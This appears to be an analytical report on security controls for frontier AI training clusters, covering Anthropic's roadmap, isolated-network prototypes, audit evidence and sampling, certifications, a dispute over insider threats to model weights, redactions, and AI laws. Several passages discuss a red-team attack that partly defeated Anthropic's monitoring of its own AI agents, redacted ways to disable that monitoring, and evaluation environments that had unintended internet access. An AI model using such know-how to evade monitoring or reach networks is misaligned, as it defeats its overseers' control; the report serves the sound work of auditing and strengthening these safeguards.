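Pausing a cluster is expensive, but a control that permanently slows it can cost more. On a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each, two idle weeks cost about $67 million. A control that slows the cluster by 2% costs as much after 23 months. The pause may also cost less than this estimate, because a paused cluster can often do other work, while computing time lost to overhead can't be recovered. Developers should therefore measure the overhead of each control during the observe-only stage, when the design is still easy to change. This comparison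 excludes the cost of delaying a release, which may matter more to the company than the cost of the machines.

### "Leveling up across the board"

Anthropic's roadmap goal "Leveling up across the board" is to achieve a strong majority of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to the goal, alongside platform security. Anthropic had already reported the default block on outbound traffic and the identity checks between internal services as results in August, ahead of the 2027 date.

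The "strong majority" target fits poorly with Anthropic's reason for the goal, which is that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link" and so means getting many small things right. A company could complete 90% of such a list and still miss the item that an attacker uses. Any fixed share also rewards teams for finishing the easy items. A better target would name a few improvements that must all be complete and apply the majority rule to the rest.

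The deadline for the hardening goal is also a concern. In the same roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that its AI systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027, several months before the hardening goal is due. Its plan for central logs of AI development is due earlier, on 1 January 2027, so logging comes first, as in the order above.

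Anthropic has promised to avoid weakening its goals just because it cannot meet them. It gives the unredacted roadmap to all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, so thousands of insiders could notice if an item were removed.

### Prototypes of isolated networks

The strictest control that either company has discussed is a network with no outside connections, or only a few narrow ones. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of superseded roadmap entries, a small mock-up of a research environment under extreme security was one of several candidate projects in February 2026. By April, Anthropic had chosen it and set a deadline of 15 May for a list of the components needed and a first analysis of costs and timelines.

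On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September so that the same people could work on "Leveling up" first. It also wrote that, after initial discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It was probably right to put ordinary hardening first, because an isolated network still needs sound identities, logs and builds, and a company that lacks them would have the same weaknesses inside it.

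In October Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had examined the systems that would take longest to change before it could cut the network off completely. It had listed the necessary controls and begun putting them into production. It plans to deploy inference systems, which run finished models, in isolated environments "in the near future".

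This is real progress, but it doesn't settle the doubts from May. Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, although the original goal included matching physical security and the company spent its effort elsewhere. Its October update gives no figure for lost productivity, which is needed to judge whether researchers could work this way.

Inference is a sensible place to start because the program changes rarely and the data crossing the boundary is mostly text, which takes up far less space than the weights. Training is harder to isolate because researchers want new packages and datasets every week and need to look inside a model while it trains. Even if isolated inference works well, Anthropic will still have to show that training can move behind the same boundary, because unreleased weights spend their first months in the training environment.

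A companion project reached production sooner. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, which would help the company detect whether an attacker had altered or replaced a model. To support this, it now signs all the tokens (pieces of text) that pass between its internal systems. Anthropic has already used the signatures to find one fault, which it describes as extremely rare and benign.

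## Auditing the controls

On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began searching its records for cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It found possible cases the same day and stopped all such tests. A week later, Anthropic explained that the environment belonged to Irregular, a company that helps it evaluate models. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment had internet access without either of them knowing.

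The earliest known case dates from January, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. Anthropic wrote that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner, as would live monitoring or a more thorough reading of the transcripts and network logs. Checking the routes is the quickest of these, since trying to open a connection takes a few seconds.

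By the end of August, Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before each evaluation. It follows the same rule internally. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Testers should now also tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still makes sense if the configuration is wrong.

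The rule does not specify what counts as verification. A partner could attempt a connection and store the result with the transcript, which an auditor could check later, or could tick a box on a form, which leaves no such evidence.

### Evidence that a control works

An auditor needs evidence of each control's design, showing that it would stop an attack if it ran as described, and of its operation, showing that it ran on every machine it was meant to cover throughout the audit period. The auditor should also attempt something that each control forbids.

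| Claim | Evidence of design | Evidence of operation | Attempt that should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters block outbound traffic by default | Firewall rules and network policies | Results of a connection attempt from every node | Connecting from an ordinary pod to an unapproved server |
| Clusters run only images with signed provenance | Admission policy and its exemptions | Provenance for every running image; records of rejected jobs | Starting an unsigned image |
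| Credentials expire | Configured lifetimes | Age of the oldest credential that still works | Using an expired token |
| A second person approves access to weights | Approval policy | Every grant matched to a request, an approver and an end time | Approving one's own request |
| Researchers hold only the permissions they need | Role definitions | Permissions on the live cluster compared with the reviewed definitions | Reading a secret in another team's namespace |
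| The gateway limits outbound data | Gateway settings | Daily totals for every route | Sending a random file larger than the allowance |
| Weights stay in approved storage | Cloud storage policy | A search of all storage accounts for files the size of a checkpoint | Copying a harmless file from weight storage to an outside account |
| Monitoring covers every node | Alert rules | Sensor reports matched against the list of nodes | Switching off a test node's sensor without anyone noticing |

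A failed attempt is convincing evidence of a working control only if a permitted version of the same attempt succeeds. A server that rejects an expired token may be rejecting every token because of a fault, so the auditor should also present a valid one from the same machine. The auditor should also check why the attempt failed. If the API server refuses an unsigned image because the job asked for too many accelerators, the refusal doesn't show whether the signature check works.

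The self-approval test needs two accounts that belong to the same person, such as an engineer's everyday account and administrator account. Most approval systems stop an account from approving its own request, but fewer detect when the same person approves it from a second account.

Auditors should collect the evidence themselves where they can. A screenshot shows one setting on one machine, at a moment the audited team chose. Auditors get better evidence by watching someone export the whole year's records and then choosing which entries to examine. If the company runs automated probes that attempt forbidden actions every hour, the auditor can check the history of their results for gaps.

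An empty log can mean that nothing happened or that the logging wasn't working. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's data vendors worked for eleven months without its biological weapons classifiers. An auditor who asked for all flagged exchanges from that period would have received an empty list, as if the classifiers had been working and nobody had misused the model. The auditor could have found the gap on the first day by using a vendor's account to send a harmless test prompt that the classifiers should block.

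### Sampling and its limits

Suppose a cluster has 400 nodes and three of them lack the outbound block, perhaps because an engineer rebuilt them from an old disk image. An auditor picks 25 nodes at random and tests each one. The first faulty node escapes if it is among the 375 that the auditor did not pick. The second must then be among 374 of the remaining 399, and the third among 373 of the remaining 398. The chance that all three escape is

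(375 × 374 × 373) ÷ (400 × 399 × 398) ≈ 0.82

So the auditor misses all three faulty nodes about 82% of the time, and an attacker could use any one of them. The table gives the chance that every tested node passes, for different sample sizes and numbers of faulty nodes.

| Nodes tested | One faulty node | Three faulty nodes | 40 faulty nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 94% | 82% | 7% |
| 100 | 75% | 42% | Under 0.1% |
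| 253 | 37% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 400 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A sample of 25 nodes is likely to find a fault that affects a tenth of the cluster. If only three nodes are faulty, the auditor would need to test 253 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, so it is simpler to test all 400. A script that tests one node at a time, at five seconds each, would finish in about 33 minutes. Testing a fresh sample of 25 every day would take 16 days to reach the same 95% chance.

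A control needs automated checks of every node when a single exception can defeat it and a program can evaluate the result. The outbound block and the monitoring sensors meet both conditions. Part of the approval process does too, because a query can compare the requester and the approver in every access grant.

Sampling still makes sense for questions that need human judgement, such as whether an approver should have accepted a justification. Careless approval tends to be a habit, so reading 25 justifications out of 1,000 will usually show whether approvers take the task seriously, but it will probably miss a single request from a thief.

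An auditor who tests every node on a list will still miss any machine the list omits, and forgotten machines are the ones most likely to lack the latest rules. The auditor should therefore first check the list against the cloud bill and the network logs. Anthropic's July search of its transcripts was also incomplete, and the company found a fourth incident only while assembling transcripts for METR to investigate. The Office of Rep. Casar asked which time period, models and types of evaluation the July search covered, and an auditor should ask the same about any sample.

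### What certificates and security tests establish

Companies publish which certificates they hold far more often than they publish their test results. The common kinds of assessment differ in what they test, and the company being assessed has a lot of influence over the scope of each.

| Assessment | What it establishes | Who sets the scope | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Selected controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, according to an accounting firm that tested samples | The company describes the system and chooses any criteria beyond security | Systems outside the description; rare faults |
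| ISO 27001 | The company has a working process for finding and treating security risks | The company decides which parts of the organisation to include | Whether a particular control stops an attack |
| Penetration test | What skilled testers could break into in the time they had | The company and the testers agree on targets and methods | Flaws in other systems, or ones that take longer to find |
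| Red team exercise | Whether an attacker with a goal can reach it, and whether defenders notice | The company's leaders set the goal and the limits | Routes that the team did not try |
| Bug bounty | What outsiders found in return for a reward | The company lists the eligible systems and types of flaw | Anything outsiders cannot reach, including most of a training cluster |

SOC 2 also has a Type 1 report, which covers only the design of the controls on a single date. Type 2 is more useful because it also covers how the controls operate, but the auditors work largely from samples, which can miss problems like the three faulty nodes. The full report lists the exceptions the auditors found. Companies normally show it only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public learns only that it exists. The report may also leave out the cloud provider's controls and refer readers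 to the provider's own report.

Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 has requirements written for model weights. A company could hold both for the service it sells and leave its research clusters out of scope. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore ask for the scope statement first.

A penetration test of the cluster comes closer to showing whether the controls work. But a report with no serious findings may mean that the defences are good, that the testers had too little time, or that the rules excluded the most important systems. The company should publish at least the test's date, its duration, where the testers started and whether they reached the model weights. Testers who start with an ordinary researcher's account will learn more about Kubernetes permissions than testers who start on the internet and never get in.

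A red team can also test detection, provided the people on call don't know about the exercise. The most informative public example is a test of Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, because an outsider tried to defeat a specific control and the company disclosed that the attempt had partly succeeded. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched.

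None of these assessments would have found the open connection at Irregular unless someone had included the partner's environment in the scope.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

In 2024, OpenAI wrote that a leading outside security consultancy had penetration-tested its research environment. It also used internal and external red teams to simulate attackers. The penetration test is more relevant to training clusters than a product certificate would be, because OpenAI names the research environment as the target. OpenAI did not name the consultancy or disclose the scope or findings. The test also predates the changes OpenAI made in 2026, so it provides little evidence about the current environment.

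OpenAI had not chosen a compliance standard for its research environment at that time. It was considering adding AI-specific controls to existing standards, because it thought protecting model weights was too unusual for a standard framework to cover. That seems right, and it is a reason to be cautious about relying on compliance certificates in this field.

Anthropic listed four certifications and attestations in May 2025:

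- SOC 2 Type 2
- ISO 27001
- ISO 42001, which covers the management of AI systems
- CSA STAR Level 2, an outside assessment of cloud security

Anthropic did not give their scope in the same report. It also wrote that third-party audits of its initial design for the ASL-3 controls had produced important suggestions for improvement. This is good evidence that outsiders examined the plans and that Anthropic listened. But the audits concerned the design, and Anthropic did not name the auditors or say which suggestions it adopted.

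Anthropic relies on continuing penetration tests and bug bounties for evidence that its controls work in practice. In these, outside experts look for weaknesses that could expose the model weights. Its separate bounty for universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably get past a model's safeguards, does not test whether someone could steal the model.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard anticipated that 5% to 10% of employees would need to work on security, and Anthropic reported 5.2%, including "security-adjacent" roles. An auditor could easily check this figure against staff records, but it measures the effort put into security rather than how much protection that effort provides.

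Outsiders can do a little checking by comparing a company's plans with its later reports. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for its ASL-3 controls, which included honeypots with fake model weights and a requirement that software packages carry provenance metadata. The May 2025 report confirms that Anthropic uses honeypots. It mentions package verification but not the provenance requirement. This may only be a difference in wording, but an auditor should ask about it.

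### The dispute over Anthropic's own standard

In November 2025, a critic publicly argued that Anthropic was probably violating its ASL-3 security standard, which promises strong protection against several groups, including corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models were running in many ordinary Amazon and Google data centres, and Microsoft was about to host them too. All three companies have reasons to want a competitor's model.

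The critic argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, the company's own team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines and alter the access logs. It is very hard to stop a competent team from reading the memory of a machine it physically controls. Anthropic had itself published a paper on measures that would make this harder, but the critic thought most of them were not yet standard in data centres.

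The critic thought a theft was unlikely, and guessed there was about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. The critic objected because Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for its own suppliers.

A senior member of Anthropic's security staff replied that ASL-3 protections cover every environment where the company deploys its models, including the clouds, but said they could not discuss particular partners. Another employee argued that the scenario was out of scope. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic had changed a footnote in its policy to exclude all "sophisticated insiders". The earlier text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, according to Anthropic's history of the policy.

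The exclusion depends on who counts as an insider. The critic's reading is the more natural one, because the footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and a data-centre technician at Amazon is not an employee of Anthropic. On its own, the footnote's test of access to "systems that process model weights" could include such a technician.

The second employee later narrowed the disagreement, explaining that they had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights and were not sure why the policy used different words. On that understanding, provider staff who can touch the machines but have no authorised access are in scope. The employee had the impression that Anthropic is highly protected against such staff, but said that the decision was not theirs and that they did not know all the details.

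The remaining question is mostly a factual one about hardware. One participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which gives Amazon's operators no means of logging in to a customer's machine, and to a review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps in that claim. The critic answered that people with physical control of hardware have a long history of defeating such protections. Both could be right, since a system can shut out administrators and still be vulnerable to someone who opens the case.

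The following evidence would go a long way towards settling the matter:

- A definition of "insider" that says which staff at each provider it covers, and roughly how many people that is.
- A list of the types of machine that hold decrypted weights, and whether each type encrypts its memory.
- Proof that Anthropic releases decryption keys only to machines that can show they are running approved software, with a record that the provider cannot edit.
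- A physical test, in which an independent team gets unsupervised time with each type of machine, loaded with a worthless model, and tries to extract it.

If the team got the model out of a standard machine without Anthropic noticing, the critic would be right about the 2025 standard. If the team failed on every type of machine, Anthropic's claim would look much stronger. Anthropic's public documents do not settle any of the four points.

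ai.rud.is found that the August 2026 Risk Report still lists corporate espionage among the threats the protections cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. For the models ASL-3 was written for, however, it recommends that the industry take precautions only against "opportunistic theft". A theft planned by a provider's executives would hardly count as opportunistic, so the newer wording is easier to satisfy.

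### What redactions protect and hide

Anthropic's policy allows it to redact its risk reports to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or someone's privacy. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason for it.

Some security details should stay private. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring of internal AI use, but it omits the specific weaknesses from the public version. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wanted to keep them out of search engines and training data. A future model trained on the list could use it to evade monitoring, which gives Anthropic a stronger reason for secrecy than most companies have.

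Outsiders can't check how much of the company a control covers. If a redacted caveat exempted one provider from Anthropic's default block on outbound traffic, the public claim would read the same. Outsiders also can't see how many exceptions are open or how long faults stay unfixed, and these figures would be better evidence of a security programme's quality than a list of controls.

Developers could publish some of those figures without helping an attacker much. Suppose a company reported that the outbound block passed its test on 99.2% of nodes in the last quarter, and that the longest failure lasted nine days. An attacker would not learn which nodes failed, and the public could compare both figures with the next quarter's. A company could also publish a hash of the full report, so that a reviewer who saw it years later could confirm that nobody had changed it.

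The usual compromise is to share the full text with a trusted reviewer, as Anthropic has done with METR, but this makes the reviewer a target as well. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information leaked, but considers both incidents near misses.

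One way to reduce this risk is to have reviewers read the material on the developer's own systems. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that Anthropic has given METR's researchers access like that of its employees. Such access could also let them inspect settings and logs directly, which even an unredacted report would not allow.

### External review under the scaling policy

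Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it belongs to a period in which AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

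Anthropic decides whether a model meets the first condition. Its chief executive, its board, the officer responsible for the policy and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that the second is met. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review whether or not the conditions hold. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested one for the August report and should at least do so next time.

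The terms of a required review are fairly strong. Anthropic says that:

- reviewers may have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff;
- the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer;
- reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons;
- apart from confidential information, they may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review.

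These terms are better than the ones METR had for its voluntary review of part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not alter any conclusion.

The main weakness of the review as a check on a training cluster's controls is that Anthropic's policy gives the reviewer no right to test anything. The reviewer judges whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the redactions are reasonable, and Anthropic expects to spend some time answering questions. The policy also requires expertise in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities and behaviour but doesn't mention network security, so a reviewer could qualify without any experience in it.

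Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review does not assess "substantive outcomes". It would catch a procedural lapse like the one Anthropic reported in 2024, when it finished a round of evaluations three days late, but not a node without an outbound block.

Another commitment in the policy may be more useful to an auditor. Anthropic promises to keep its practice in line with the safeguards described in its risk reports, or to report noteworthy departures from them. An auditor could take each statement about weight security in one report and ask for evidence that it remained true until the next report. The auditor would have to take the redacted caveats into account, because without them the audit would test a broader promise than the one Anthropic made.

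METR's investigation of the four incidents goes further than any of these reviews. Under the agreement that Anthropic described in September, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. METR can therefore compare what Anthropic wrote with the underlying records. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. However, the investigation is about the models' behaviour during the tests, and the security of the training clusters may come up only in passing.

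### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its measures against them. The law does not set a level of security or require an independent audit.

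SB 53 allows developers to make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. They must describe the character of each redaction, justify it as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign government could steal a model's weights and the developer could have no duty under that provision to report it.

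Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act relies mainly on disclosure and does not require an annual independent audit. From 1 January 2027, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The scope of the audits will determine how much they reveal about training clusters. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its published framework may never test a network connection, particularly if the framework describes the controls in a sentence or two.

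The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and must include insiders and non-state outside groups. ASL-3, by contrast, leaves out insiders who can reach the weights. The Code also lists protections for the weights, such as encryption and strict control over who and what may access them. It calls for regular security testing, with independent outside reviewers where the developer lacks the expertise.

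Developers that expect an audit in 2028 should start storing their test results well before then, because nobody can test retroactively whether the outbound block was working on every node the previous March. A missing policy is easier to fix, since an engineer can write it the week before the auditors arrive.
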